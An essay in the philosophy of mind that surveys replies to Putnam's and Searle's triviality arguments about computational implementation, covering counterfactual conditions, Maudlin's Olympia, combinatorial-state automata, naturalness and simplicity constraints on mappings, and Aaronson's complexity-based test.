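Putnam's version of this trick covered only a run with the number 7. Here the labels are also right for what would have happened with 9, or with 7 followed by some unexpected input. The device therefore satisfies every strong conditional for the prime tester, even though whoever draws up the map does all the division. Chalmers calls the result counterintuitive but says that, on this definition, we seem to have to accept it.

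Chalmers is right to be troubled, because functionalism faces almost the same problem again. Two people who behave alike in all circumstances would implement the same automata if each carried a video camera to record inputs and a dial in a pocket. If minds depended only on automata of this kind, both people would have the same mental life whatever went on in their heads. Ned Block's giant lookup table may implement these automata too. Any physically possible table is finite, so whether it does depends on whether we excuse the transitions missing where the table ends. Chalmers asks whether a human being with a finite lifetime is any better off.

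Disqualifying the memory because it doesn't affect the device's output would also disqualify the divisions that a genuine prime tester carries out, since the tester always prints zero whatever their results. Chalmers leaves that repair open and instead switches to a different kind of model, automata whose states have separate parts.

The counterfactual reply thus excludes the bare rock and Searle's wall, which almost certainly doesn't respond to changes as WordStar would. But it still admits any system with a few simple accessories, although if the automaton has inputs and outputs, the system must also behave correctly.

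### Can an unused possibility affect a mind?

Others object that requiring lawful transitions is too demanding. Whether counterfactuals help determine which computation a system implements is a separate question from whether they help determine what, if anything, the system experiences. It seems hard to deny that they help determine the computation. A smoke alarm that stayed silent all night was monitoring for smoke only if smoke would have set it off, and that depends on wiring that did nothing all night. The question about experience is harder, and philosophers who press it usually accept the point about computation.

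Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, asks how little a machine can do while still running a program. On a computational theory of consciousness, anything that runs a certain program on certain data would feel a toothache. Suppose a machine called Klara runs this program. Its memory is a row of water troughs, each full or empty, and Maudlin rearranges them so that Klara visits them from left to right on this run. If Klara has to visit a trough twice, he puts a second one further along and connects the two with a pipe.

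Maudlin then designs a simpler machine, Olympia, whose only moving part is an arm that passes along the row and fills or empties each trough exactly as Klara would have done. The arm alone runs no interesting program, because it makes the same movements whatever the troughs contain. So Maudlin adds a float and a copy of Klara at each trough. Each copy is set to the state Klara would have reached at that point and held still by a block of wood between its gears. If a trough's contents differ from what the run requires, the float moves, a chain pulls out the block, the copy takes over and the arm stops. Olympia now meets every counterfactual condition for the program, but none of the floats or copies move during the actual run.

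A computational theory implies that Olympia has a toothache, since Olympia runs the program. It also implies that the arm alone does not have one, since the arm computes nothing beyond a fixed response. Yet the physical activity is the same in both cases. Maudlin holds that what someone experiences at a time depends entirely on the physical activity at that time. If he is right, the theory leads to a contradiction.

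In a further case, he hangs a thin piece of metal between the gears of every frozen copy, where it touches nothing. The copies would now jam if released, so Olympia no longer runs the program and, according to the theory, the toothache is gone. In another case, the chains slowly rust from one run to the next until they would snap if pulled. The theory implies that the toothache must stop at some point, even though the same things happen during every run.

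A defender can reply that the rust is a real physical difference. Whether a chain would hold depends on its present condition, so the theory makes experience depend on the machine's whole present structure, not on events that never happen. Maudlin restricts it to the parts that are doing something. He anticipates this kind of reply and answers that it still doesn't explain how an untouched piece of metal could affect experience. He also observes that defenders of machine minds often ask how it could matter whether silicon or neurons carry the same signals. If they trust that intuition, they can't easily dismiss the one about Olympia.

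Hardcastle, in *Conscious Computations*, objects that Maudlin misunderstands the difference between an algorithm for computing a function and the actual computations, and she thinks a computational theory of consciousness is still viable. Chalmers replies to Maudlin only in a footnote, saying that counterfactual conditionals are part of computational organisation and that the argument needs a full treatment of its own.

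In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) reaches a broader conclusion with a simpler argument. He starts with Turing's example of a wheel that clicks through three positions, one a second, unless somebody applies a brake. The wheel's state table branches because the next position depends on the brake. If we know that the brake will stay off, the branches disappear and the wheel repeats a single cycle. Any automaton loses its branches once its inputs are fixed in advance, and a simple counter can then match its states by Putnam's method.

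Bishop next imagines a robot, R1, whose program has all the organisation Chalmers requires. R1 looks steadily at a red square and, we suppose, has a vivid experience of red. A second robot, R2, gets the same sequence of states from an arbitrary physical system labelled by Putnam's method. If counterfactuals matter to consciousness, only R1 sees red.

1. At a branch point in R1's program, delete a sequence of transitions that the robot does not enter when its input is the red square.
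2. Repeat this until no branches remain and R1 has become a copy of R2. The robot goes through the same states at every stage and keeps reporting a red square.
3. If R2 has no experience of red, the experience must have changed somewhere along the way.
4. Any two neighbouring robots in the series differ only by some transitions that neither of them uses, and it is implausible that such a difference could change an experience.
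5. So R2 sees red if R1 does, and so does any open physical system with suitable labels.

The argument adapts one of Chalmers's own, in which gradually replacing a brain's parts is supposed to leave experience intact. According to Bishop, Chalmers answered that the two cases differ because the robot at the end of this series is no longer sensitive to its input and merely acts like a clockwork toy. Bishop responds by supposing that the link between R1's camera and its image store breaks, so that the store holds a red square whatever is in front of the camera. R1 is then as insensitive to the scene as the final robot, but its program reads the same data as before, so its experience should be the same.

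This response doesn't help Bishop, because the broken link is upstream of the program and leaves all its branches intact. If the store held a blue circle, the robot would report one. The robot is like the paralysed person whose visual cortex would still respond to stimulation. The deletions remove that inner sensitivity too, so the broken link can't show that they are harmless.

Step 2 also makes a larger change than it appears to. Deleting unused branches leaves a robot whose processor still fetches data and passes signals between its parts, while R2 may be driven by a counter that does neither. Bishop treats the two as copies on the principle that only the sequence of computational states matters. Someone who thinks that the physical organisation behind the sequence matters will not accept that they are copies. Step 4 is much stronger, and Chalmers's remark about clockwork toys doesn't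 explain why the loss of an unused branch should dim an experience.

Neither argument re-establishes Putnam's claim about implementation. Bishop defends only the weaker thesis that every open system implements the trace of a program on a given input over a limited time. Maudlin designs Olympia to satisfy the counterfactuals because he agrees that it would not otherwise be running the program. Both arguments instead challenge the thesis that the right computation is sufficient for a mind. Bishop concludes that functionalism implies that too many things have experience, while Maudlin still allows that having the right program may be necessary for consciousness, so long as the activity in the system directly supports its counterfactual structure.

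He grants that intelligence and understanding look more like dispositions than a toothache does, so idle machinery might count towards them. He still finds it absurd that Olympia should solve a problem intelligently without the extra pieces of metal and stupidly with them, when its motions are the same. An ordinary case makes this less puzzling. A pupil who recites 7 × 8 from memory but could have worked it out has the ability to multiply and didn't use it this time. Olympia's frozen copies likewise give it an ability that it doesn't use to produce this answer. Under the definition with strong conditionals, the ability matters, and Olympia counts as running the program whether or not it uses that ability.

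## The causal-structure reply: parts must vary independently

A state of an FSA is only a label, which a mapping can assign to any state of a device as a whole. This is why a device that prints only zeros could count as a prime tester once it had a dial and an input memory. But the states of real computers and brains have parts that act on one another. A Turing machine has a head and many squares of tape, and a brain has billions of neurons. Chalmers therefore switches to a kind of automaton whose description includes the parts, and he requires the physical system to have parts that match.

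### Automata whose states have components

A combinatorial-state automaton (CSA) is an automaton whose state is a list of components, [S1, S2, …, Sn]. Each component has finitely many possible values, called substates, and its own rule, which gives its next value as a function of the whole list and the input. Inputs and outputs can be lists too.

A three-digit binary counter is a small example. At each step it receives either a pulse, which adds one, or a blank, which leaves the digits unchanged. On a pulse, the last digit always flips, the middle digit flips if the last was 1, and the first digit flips if both of the others were 1. So a pulse changes 011 (three) to 100 (four), and 111 back to 000.

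A physical system implements a CSA if we can divide it into separate regions, one for each component, and map the physical states of each region to the values of its component, so that a strong conditional holds for every transition. If the three regions are in states that map to 0, 1 and 1 and a pulse arrives, this must cause them to enter states that map to 1, 0 and 0, however they came to be in their earlier states. Often a rule depends on only a few components, so we can require a narrower conditional. For example, the region for the middle digit must respond correctly to its own state, the last digit's state and the pulse, whatever state the first digit's region is in.

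CSAs can't compute anything that FSAs can't, as long as the lists are finite. The counter has eight possible states, so an FSA with states named 0 to 7 can do the same computation. But to implement the FSA, a physical system needs only eight groups of total states that follow one another correctly. To implement the CSA, it needs three regions with two groups of states each, and every combination of those groups has to lead to the right next combination.

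This gives Chalmers a second answer about the person who is blind, deaf and completely paralysed. A CSA has a complicated structure even without inputs or outputs, because each component responds to the others. The person's brain still satisfies many conditionals about what would happen if a given neuron were in a different state.

### Why a separate memory in each part fails

One might try to revive Putnam's argument by giving each region its own input memory, so that it appends every input to the string it already contains. If the regions for the first, middle and last digits contain the strings a, b and c, then input I changes the state from [a, b, c] to [aI, bI, cI].

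We label p as 0 and q and r as 1, so the digits are 011. A pulse, P, produces [pP, qP, rP]. The counter should now read 100, and the map still works if we label pP as 1 and the other two strings as 0.

Suppose the last region had contained a different string, r′, which the map labels 0, with the other regions unchanged. The digits would have been 010, and a pulse should have taken them to 011, with the first digit still 0. But the last region does not affect the first, so the first would have gone to pP again, which the map already labels 1.

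This problem doesn't arise for an FSA, because its labels belong to total states, so [pP, qP, rP] could have one label and [pP, qP, r′P] another. In a CSA, pP needs a single label that is correct whatever the neighbouring regions contain. Recombining component states, as Chalmers calls it, exposes the failure.

The failure depends on interaction between the parts. The last digit flips on every pulse regardless of the others, so a separate memory can implement that digit. If no component of a CSA depended on another, separate memories and dials would implement all of it. Dividing a state into components therefore does little to block the triviality argument unless the components affect one another, as they do in any plausible model of a mind.

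### The false implementation that survives

To avoid the recombination problem, every region has to record what was in every other region. Chalmers describes a system that does this by copying the input and the contents of all regions into each region. The state [a, b, c] with input I becomes [abcI, abcI, abcI], where abcI is the four strings joined end to end.

| Digits before the pulse | Correct next value of first digit | First region with separate memories | First region with full copying |
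|---|---|---|---|
| 011 | 1 | pP | pqrP |
| 010 | 0 | pP | pqr′P |

With separate memories, one string needs two labels. With full copying there are two strings, so each can have the label it needs. For region i, the rule for labelling is

f_i(abcI) = step_i(f_1(a), f_2(b), f_3(c), I),

where f_i is that region's map and step_i is the rule for its component. The same string can have different labels in different regions. After a pulse at 011, for example, pqrP stands for 1 in the first region and 0 in the other two. Recombining the regions later does no harm either, since the next strings will record exactly which combination came before.

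The system satisfies every strong conditional for the counter, and we could construct a map for any other CSA with three components and the same inputs.

The drawback is that the strings grow exponentially. If each string has length L at one step, each string at the next step contains three strings of that length plus one symbol for the input. Ignoring that symbol, the strings triple in length at every step, so after 100 steps they are 3^100, or about 5 × 10^47, times as long.

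A more compact code would not avoid this. If there are n components, each with k possible values, they can form k^n combinations. Each component must be able to register all of them, so at the next step it needs k^n possible values. One step later it needs (k^n)^n, or k^(n²), and after t steps k^(n^t). Storing one of k^m values takes space proportional to m, so the space each component needs is multiplied by n at every step.

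This calculation applies to systems that preserve every difference "blindly", as Chalmers puts it, in case the mapping needs it. A genuine three-digit counter needs room for only one binary digit in each region, however long it runs. It doesn't need to record how it reached 011, because its rules apply in the same way however it got there. A system that discarded exactly the differences that don't matter to the rules would have the structure the CSA describes, so it would be a genuine implementation.

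The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. If each atom could store one symbol, a copying system with three components would run out of atoms by step 168, and one with a billion components would last about nine steps. Chalmers concludes that no practical system could work this way, and probably no physically possible one. A rock or a wall can't implement a complicated CSA this way. Very short runs are possible, since five steps of the three-digit counter require strings only about 243 times as long, which a laptop could easily store. But a mind would have a vast number of components and run for a long time, which rules out a false implementation of one.

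A copying system of unlimited size is still logically possible, and Chalmers finds that troubling. One could accept that so much happens in such a system that it implements every computation, much as Borges's Library of Babel contains every possible book. Whether it would also have every mind depends on how strongly computation and minds are linked. If the right computation produces a mind only given the actual laws of nature, it doesn't follow that a system forbidden by those laws would have one. If the link holds with logical necessity, the copying system would have a mind for each suitable CSA. Chalmers would prefer to say that the system lacks the right causal structure and implements none of these CSAs, but then his definition needs another condition.

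### Two unfinished repairs

He suggests two but develops neither. One is uniformity, which would require a single kind of causal mechanism behind each transition of the CSA. In an ordinary electronic counter, the same few switches raise the first digit whenever the other two are 1. In the copying system, a huge assortment of strings counts as 011, and that assortment grows at every step.

But copying is a uniform process. The disorder is in the map, which groups together strings that share only their labels. A uniformity condition would have to specify which physical states are similar enough to be grouped together. Yet earlier in the same paper, Chalmers declines to object to Putnam's strange groupings because there seems to be no objective distinction between natural and unnatural states on which to base an objection. Matthias Scheutz, whose criticism Shagrir reports, argued in 2001 that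 the theory lacks a restriction it needs on groupings.

The other repair is to require causal relevance, which would disqualify records that play no part in what the system does. The prime tester case already counted against judging relevance by output alone. Judging it by effects on the system's later internal states would not disqualify the copying system's records, since each string goes into the next ones. The condition therefore has to specify what a record must be relevant to, a problem Chalmers leaves to future work.

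### What counts as a separate part?

The definition also requires each component to correspond to a distinct physical region. Chalmers proves that without this independence condition, or a similar one, a CSA is no harder to implement than the corresponding FSA.

A clock hand that moves through eight positions, numbered 0 to 7, and then starts again shows why. It implements the eight-state FSA for a counter that receives a pulse at every step. Now define the three digits by joining positions with "or":

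| Digit | Positions at which it counts as 1 |
|---|---|
| First | 4, 5, 6 or 7 |
| Middle | 2, 3, 6 or 7 |
| Last | 1, 3, 5 or 7 |

At position 3 the digits are 011, and at position 4 they are 100. All eight transitions are correct, and they would be correct from any starting position. We can also set any combination of digits by moving the hand, so the recombination test doesn't rule out this trick. But the hand is a single object and doesn't have three interacting parts.

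The general proof works the same way. Suppose a system implements the FSA under a map f. For component i and value j, collect every physical state that f sends to an FSA state in which component i has value j, and let that collection stand for the value. For each component, these collections don't overlap, and together they cover all the states that f labels. Because the system already makes the FSA's transitions, it makes the CSA's transitions too. The proof relies on global maps, in which each component's value can depend on the state of the whole system. The independence condition rules out such maps by requiring each component's value to depend only on what is in its own region.

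Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, also argues that writing a state as a list excludes nothing by itself, because we can turn any list of numbers into a single number by using them as powers of successive primes. For the counter, 011 becomes 2^0 × 3^1 × 5^1 = 15, and 100 becomes 2. An FSA that goes from 15 to 2 has the same states and transitions as the CSA, but its states are not lists. Sprevak considers the independence condition the most important part of the account.

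Requiring each component to occupy a separate region may be too strict a way to make the parts independent. Computers with virtual memory keep a value wherever there is free space and use a pointer, a stored address, to find it again, so the same piece of memory may hold one component now and another a moment later. Sprevak adds that radio signals of different frequencies can carry different values through the same place at the same time, and that some early computers stored values as pulses travelling through a tube of mercury and told them apart by their delays. It would be odd to say that these machines don't compute because their components share a region.

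Chalmers proposes either loosening the condition or defining implementation in two stages. In the two-stage version, the computer implements a more detailed CSA whose components include the memory cells and the pointers, and a mathematical relation connects this CSA to the original one. This suits virtual memory because following a pointer is a simple, fixed procedure. But the relation must also be restricted, because if any function could connect the two CSAs, global maps would be allowed again and the collapse proof would apply at the second stage.

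Mallah, in *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations*, proposes criteria for independence based on information rather than space, while Sprevak would appeal to what the physical features represent. The question of which parts are independent also matters for neural networks, where the obvious parts are the units of a layer but a map may mix them all. Geiger and colleagues ask whether a stronger triviality argument arises there in spite of CSAs.

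### Are separate regions enough?

Sprevak argues that the rule is also too weak. By Putnam's theorem, each of several touching regions of a rock implements any automaton we like. We can treat the borders between these regions as inputs and outputs, and label the states of the borders with whatever signals the automata are supposed to exchange. The rock as a whole then seems to go through the states of a CSA, with a separate region for each component.

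This works for what actually happens in the rock. Sprevak says it isn't hard to add transitions that would also hold in other circumstances, but recombination makes it very hard. If the last region had been in a different state, the first region might have had to enter a state with a different label, and nothing about a rock guarantees that the difference would cross the border in time. Borders that reliably passed on every difference would bring back the explosion in size. Separate regions are therefore not enough on their own, but the objection doesn't rule out that they are enough when combined with strong conditionals.

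Brown (2012), in *Combinatorial-state automata and models of computation*, suggests that finite CSAs without inputs still have trivial implementations, very similar to those CSAs were meant to avoid. How far this triviality extends depends on when the parts have to be recombined. Suppose the three regions exchange copies of their starting states once, and from then on each keeps the copies and runs a clock. We can label each region at each moment with the digit the counter would show by then. This map gives the right sequence from every combination of starting digits, and the strings stop growing after the first step.

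But if someone changes one region later, the others still follow their old records. Suppose the system starts at 011 and moves to 100, and someone then changes the last digit to 1, making the state 101. The next state should be 110, but the middle region still follows the original sequence from 100 to 101, so it shows 0 instead of 1. The trick therefore satisfies a definition that requires correct sequences from different starting states, but not one that, like Chalmers's, requires correct transitions from every state.

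### Does every computation fit this form?

Chalmers wants to derive the conditions for implementing any computation by translating it into a CSA. For a Turing machine, one component holds the state of the head and each square of the tape has its own component. He thinks programs in languages such as LISP and C can also be translated in principle, although with more work.

Brown doubts that a CSA is a model of computation in the usual sense, because CSAs don't show algorithms clearly and are too powerful. A CSA's rule may be any function of the whole list, so it can do any computation in one step, even multiplying two long numbers. Brown adds that, without further restrictions, CSAs can "compute" functions that no Turing machine can. This must involve infinite lists, which the definition allows, because a Turing machine can look up any function that fits in a finite table. These complaints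 concern what a CSA tells us about a method of calculation. They don't show that implementation is any easier, since a physical system that implemented the one-step multiplier would really have to multiply in one step.

Sprevak raises a similar worry that translating a Turing machine into a CSA can preserve its results but misdescribe how it gets them. A Turing machine separates data, on the tape, from control, in the head, while a CSA has a single list of components, all of the same kind. A head on square 1 must also pass over every square in between to read square 15,000, whereas any component of a CSA can depend immediately on any other. Adding labels for data and control, and extra steps for moving along the tape, would amount to rebuilding the Turing machine inside the CSA, and other models would need different and sometimes incompatible additions. His examples include ACT-R, a model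 of cognition that distinguishes stored facts from procedures, and MOSAIC, a model of motor control whose parts don't operate in sync.

He concludes that a system implements a Turing machine only if its head and tape are physically different kinds of thing. This goes too far, because a laptop that simulates a Turing machine may keep the head's state and the tape's contents in the same memory chip, and most people would still say it implements the machine. The weaker claim, that a translation can lose distinctions that matter to cognitive scientists, is more convincing. Miłkowski likewise finds the CSA format too narrow for the behavioural sciences and gives timing as an example of what it omits. Two systems could implement the same CSA even if one took a thousand times as long over each step, but a psychologist who measures reaction times would want to tell them apart.

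Chalmers wrote his general account in 1993. When the *Journal of Cognitive Science* arranged to publish it with commentaries in 2012, his only change was an added footnote. He was still sympathetic to its views "in broad outline if not in every detail".

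## The naturalness reply: only natural or simple maps count

The counterfactual and causal-structure replies allow almost any grouping of microstates, as long as the transitions and parts meet the required conditions. The naturalness reply restricts the grouping itself. The microstates that Putnam joins with "or" to make a state need have nothing in common except their label. If only natural or simple groupings counted, the rock would apparently implement very little. It is difficult, however, to define "natural" or "simple" in a way that excludes the rock but still includes a laptop.

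### Newman's objection and Lewis's answer

The problem is older than the digital computer. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell argued that we know only the structure of the physical world beyond our perceptions. He thought we know that things there stand in relations with a certain pattern, but not what the things or the relations are like in themselves. Max Newman replied in 1928 that this is almost no knowledge.

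Suppose we learn only that four objects stand in some relation that runs in a cycle, from the first to the second, third and fourth and back to the first. A spoon, a shoe, the Moon and Paris stand in such a relation, because in logic a relation is a set of ordered pairs, and the pairs spoon–shoe, shoe–Moon, Moon–Paris and Paris–spoon form a cycle. Any four objects allow 2^16, or 65,536, sets of ordered pairs, and six of those sets are cycles through all four objects. So we learned only that there are four objects. Russell conceded this point in a letter.

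Putnam has a little less freedom than Newman. He can't choose the relation, because b has to come after a in time, but he can choose what goes into a and b. Like Newman, he otherwise only needs enough members.

In papers from 1983 and 1984, David Lewis answered a related argument by Putnam about what words refer to. Lewis held that a small minority of properties are natural, meaning that things that share them really resemble one another. Physicists try to list the perfectly natural ones, such as mass and charge. The more simply we can define another property in terms of these, the more natural it is. If Russell's claim concerns only natural relations, it can easily be false, since no natural relation seems to lead from a spoon to a shoe to the Moon. Similarly, a rock would implement the toggle only if a and b were natural enough.

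Chalmers doesn't take this route, because he wants it to be an objective matter whether something has a mind and he sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states. Lewis would say that physics provides the distinction, but his distinction comes in degrees, and a definition of implementation needs a cut-off. If a map may take a hundred words of physics to define but not a hundred and one, somebody has to explain why the extra word decides whether a system has a mind. Schiller, in *The Swapping Constraint*, quotes a 2012 remark in which Chalmers still lists a naturalness constraint among possible additions to his account and leaves the matter open.

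Real computers raise another difficulty. A laptop that encrypts its disk can store the letter "e" in two places as patterns with no physical resemblance, yet it has certainly stored the same letter twice. A fairly short rule decodes both patterns, so the simplicity of the rule may be a better test than resemblance among the states.

### Godfrey-Smith's bucket

In 2009 Godfrey-Smith published a triviality argument that applies to systems with inputs and outputs. Schiller explains it using the example of a machine that sells drinks for 15 cents and accepts only 5-cent and 10-cent coins.

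| Credit in the machine | After a 5-cent coin | After a 10-cent coin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 cents, no drink | 10 cents, no drink |
| 5 cents | 10 cents, no drink | None, drink |
| 10 cents | None, drink | None, drink and 5 cents change |

If we now drop the coins into a bucket of water, each coin puts the water into a microstate it has never been in before and produces ripples unlike any earlier ones. A designer who knew everything about the water could fit it with a suitable transducer, an interface between a system and its surroundings, like a person's retina. The transducer does nothing when it detects certain ripples, releases a drink for others, and releases a drink with change for the rest. The bucket sells drinks correctly for as long as the designer has planned ahead. To complete the implementation, we group the water's microstates by the credit a real machine would have at that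 point.

The bucket is in effect one of Chalmers's input memories, and the transducer supplies the right input-output dependencies, which Chalmers had to assume for his result. Godfrey-Smith concludes that any sufficiently complex system could duplicate the behaviour of an intelligent agent if given a new transducer.

The designer must give the transducer an entry for every ripple a run of coins can produce. A run of three coins can produce 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 different ripples, and a run of twenty can produce 2,097,150. The real machine needs only the six entries in the table, however many coins people insert.

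Godfrey-Smith proposes limiting which total physical states we may group under one formal state. This requires giving up a popular view about the "autonomy" of functional description, that we can describe a system's organisation without regard to its physical makeup, because the makeup helps determine which groupings are allowed. Different systems can still implement the same model in different materials, as long as the limit applies only to the states of one system at a time.

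Schiller's proposed limit is that two microstates count as the same computational state only if we could swap them without changing the pattern of the system's possible histories or adjusting the transducer. In the drinks machine, one 10-cent coin and two 5-cent coins both lead to a credit of 10 cents. The resulting microstates differ slightly but are interchangeable. Schiller argues that a swap in the bucket would lead to different ripples, and that the designer would need a new transducer.

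It isn't clear that it would. If the water is in exactly the microstate that normally follows two 5-cent coins, the next coin, dropped in the same way, makes the same ripples it would have made after those two coins, and the transducer already handles those ripples. A problem arises only when the run lasts longer than the designer planned for that microstate. A strong conditional covers this case anyway, since it has to hold however the system got into its state.

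The proposal works better for parts than for whole states. Schiller gives the example of a logic gate, which we can replace with a similar gate but not with a very different one. Applied to parts, the proposal is close to Chalmers's test of recombining component states, but it raises a problem about ageing. Schiller compares an old system to a jigsaw in which only some pieces have swollen with water. A part in its childhood condition might not work in an old brain, even if the brain has run the same computation throughout. Schiller suggests that ageing may change the computation, but it would be surprising if the computation changed whenever the parts stopped fitting.

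### Labels chosen after the fact

In *What is Computation?* (1996), the philosopher Jack Copeland says that an object computes a function if we can label its parts so that a formal specification of a machine and its program is true of the object. Without further limits, a wall with enough distinguishable parts computes anything. Copeland looks at how people arrive at the labels. We run WordStar on an ordinary computer, record the contents of every register at every step, and assign those contents to regions of the wall, one time interval after another.

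Copeland objects that the labels came after the fact, since all the computing took place in the other computer. They also apply only to the period of the recording and don't cover what the wall would have done in other circumstances. He therefore admits only "honest" models, which must at least have a labelling that is not *ex post facto* and that makes the right counterfactuals true. He thinks either condition is enough to rule out the wall.

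The ban on labels assigned after the fact is weak by itself, because it doesn't matter when we assign them. Before we start a clock, we can compute the next thousand states of some automaton and assign them in order to the clock's next thousand readings. This satisfies the ban, but Copeland's better objection, that all the computing was done outside the clock, still applies.

Scheutz, in *Do Walls Compute After All?*, tries to show that walls still count as implementing automata even under both conditions together. He uses finite-state automata with inputs and divides time into intervals. The physical conditions at the wall's surface during an interval stand for whatever input the automaton receives at that step. The inside of the wall in the following interval stands for whichever state the automaton's table gives next. Scheutz claims that these labels are not assigned after the fact, because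 the rule covers every possible input in advance. He holds that the counterfactual condition is "vacuously satisfied", because the labelling exists only for a particular series of inputs and it makes no sense to ask what the wall would have done with another series. He adds that a real PC also stops working properly in a strong magnetic field.

This defence doesn't succeed. The same conditions at the wall's surface could stand for different inputs, depending on which series we have in mind, and nothing about the wall determines which. The labelling is therefore not a function of the wall's physical state, so it isn't a map in the sense of the simple mapping account. A conditional that holds only because we refuse to consider other cases is also the weak kind that Chalmers rejects. The magnetic field shows only that strong conditionals may need an exception for extraordinary surroundings.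 We should also be suspicious of a consequence Scheutz himself mentions, that with ever shorter intervals the wall could process an infinitely long input in as short a time as we like.

Scheutz has a better point about the word "honest". Copeland wants honest models to interpret the terms of a specification in the standard way. The standard interpretation may be clear enough for "register" or "memory address", but the specification of a finite-state automaton contains little except states, inputs and transitions, and almost anything can count as one of those. Scheutz takes the example to show that we need a better theory of implementation, not that Searle was right.

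### How short can Putnam's map be?

Simplicity looks easier to measure than naturalness or honesty. One measure is a map's description length, the number of bits needed to specify it in a fixed language. We can estimate this for an automaton with 16 states and no inputs that runs for 1,000 steps. Naming one of the 16 states takes four bits. Suppose the physical system contains a clock that we can already read, so we only need to turn each reading into a label.

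| What we write down | Length |
|---|---|
| A label for each of 1,000 clock readings | 1,000 × 4 = 4,000 bits |
| The automaton's table, with one next state for each of 16 states | 16 × 4 = 64 bits |
| The rule "run the automaton for t steps" | 64 bits plus a constant |

The list of labels is more than sixty times as long as the table that we are supposed to find in the clock. A limit of, say, 1,000 bits would exclude the list, and this might seem to solve the problem. But the rule in the last row produces exactly the same labels:

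f(x) = step^t(s₀)

Here t is the clock reading in microstate x, s₀ is the starting state, and step^t means looking up the next state t times. The constant covers the starting state and the instruction to repeat the lookup. For a million steps, the list would take four million bits, while the rule would stay the same length. The list contains little information because an automaton with 16 states must return to an earlier state within 16 steps and then repeat the same cycle.

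A limit on description length alone therefore doesn't exclude Putnam's map. It might exclude the map for a particular rock, if we needed a very long description to tell the time from the rock's molecules. But a rock in the morning sun warms steadily, so its temperature can serve as a clock until the afternoon. The giant copying system that Chalmers found troubling also meets the limit, since one short rule, applied repeatedly, gives every string its label.

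We could lower the limit and require the map to be shorter than the automaton's table. Given a map from a system onto an automaton's states, the system's behaviour determines the table, so each map gives at most one table. There are fewer than 2^L descriptions shorter than L bits, and there are 16^16 = 2^64 possible tables for 16 states. With a limit of 54 bits, no system could implement more than about one in a thousand of those tables. But 54 bits is less than seven characters of ordinary text, so the limit would also exclude nearly every genuine map.

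With larger automata, the maps for a computer and a clock can differ more in length. A table for about a million states (2^20) takes about 21 million bits. A computer that works through this table has it in memory, so its map only has to specify which 20 memory cells hold the current state and which voltages count as 1. A few thousand bits should be enough. If the table has no pattern, Putnam's map for a clock has to include all 21 million bits, so a limit on length would separate the two. But the programs people care about have patterns. A few lines of code can test any number for primality, although a full table of the program's states would be immense, and the clock's map can stay short by including those lines instead of the table.

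### Limiting what the map may compute

The trouble with these short maps is that we have to run the automaton ourselves to apply them. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposes a limit on this work in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). Complexity theory studies how much time and memory a computation needs, whereas description length measures only how long the instructions are.

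Aaronson's example is the claim that a waterfall plays chess. To get a move out of a waterfall, we need one procedure that turns a chess position into a starting state of the water and another that turns the final state into a move. He conjectures that for any chess program that consults a waterfall this way, there is an equally good program that uses similar time and memory and doesn't consult it. If he is right, the waterfall contributes nothing, and the two conversion procedures choose the move. With a real chess computer, the conversions consist of pressing keys and reading a screen, and nobody could get good moves from those alone.

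The same test disqualifies the device that prints only zeros but supposedly checks for primes, because whoever draws up the map could do the division using only a record of the inputs. It also disqualifies the copying system, because working out a string's label means running the whole automaton up to that point. A limit on the computing allowed in a map is also more precise than uniformity or causal relevance, Chalmers's two suggested repairs. Neural network researchers impose a similar restriction when they allow only linear alignment maps, which match a network's activations to an algorithm's variables.

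Aaronson's test is less useful for easy computations. To label a clock as a toggle, we only need to check whether its reading is even or odd. But we could predict a genuine toggle just as easily, so we would lose no more by removing it than by removing the clock. The 16-state automaton is nearly as easy to predict, because once we know its loop, we can find its state after any number of steps with one division. The test separates real from false implementations only when the computation is harder than the conversions we allow. It therefore leaves some trivial implementations of trivial automata, which Chalmers was willing to accept anyway.

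The word "harder" also needs defining. Complexity theory usually concerns how the work grows as the inputs get larger, but a chessboard always has 64 squares, and in principle a finite table could list a move for every position. We therefore have to consider chess on larger and larger boards or count the steps. The claim about waterfalls also remains a conjecture, though a very plausible one, because computer scientists rarely manage to prove that no fast method exists for a problem.

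Aaronson asks whether an equally efficient procedure for playing chess exists without the waterfall. The answer doesn't depend on the observer, so his test avoids the objection that the effort of decoding a system is a problem for the decoder and can't affect whether the system has a mind. That would be a good objection to a limit based on how hard people find the map. Even if the waterfall contributes nothing to the chess, any conclusion about experience needs a further argument.

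### Simple in which language?

Description length also depends on the language used. The usual mathematical version is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string on a chosen universal computer. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, notes that this is defined only up to a constant that depends on the computer. When we switch from one language to another, the constant is at most the length of a program that translates between them. If that program takes 10,000 bits, the choice of language hardly matters for a map of a billion bits, but it makes a comparison between 64 bits and 4,000 meaningless.

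A defender of Putnam could invent a language with a one-letter word for the rock's state a, in which "warmer than 20 degrees" takes several pages to write. In that language Putnam's map is simple and the thermostat's is not, and we have no mathematical reason to prefer our own language.

This doesn't bring back the claim that every system implements everything. No language has 2^L or more descriptions shorter than L bits, so a strange language that gives some maps short descriptions has to give others long ones. To show that a rock implements every automaton, Putnam's defender would have to keep changing the language, and we can rule that out by fixing it beforehand. But such a language might still happen to favour the automaton for a human mind. If we require its basic words to stand for natural properties, we need Lewis's distinction again. Description length may then help us measure how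 far a grouping is from the natural properties, but it can't replace them.

A limit on how much computation the map may use faces a milder version of this problem. If our way of writing down the waterfall's state already includes a good chess move, reading off the move is easy. Aaronson recognises this and replies that computer scientists always assume a reasonable encoding. For example, factoring a number is trivial if the number is given as a list of its prime factors. This leaves "reasonable" undefined, but there is less room than before to build the answer into the map, since a plain list of where the water is and how fast it moves contains no chess moves.

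### Counting independent outputs

Choi uses Kolmogorov complexity in a different way to answer Putnam. The paper defines the intelligence density of a system S as

I(S) = log N(S) / C(S),

where C(S) is the system's description length and N(S) is the number of independent outputs it can produce in response to distinct inputs. Two outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't appreciably shorten the shortest description of the other. A system "knows" a domain, such as multiplication, if N grows without limit as the problems get larger while C stays fixed. A lookup table fails this test because it needs more storage for every new answer. Choi estimates that a table of products for numbers up to 100 takes about 70,000 bits, while the ordinary method of long multiplication takes about 800 and works for numbers of any size.

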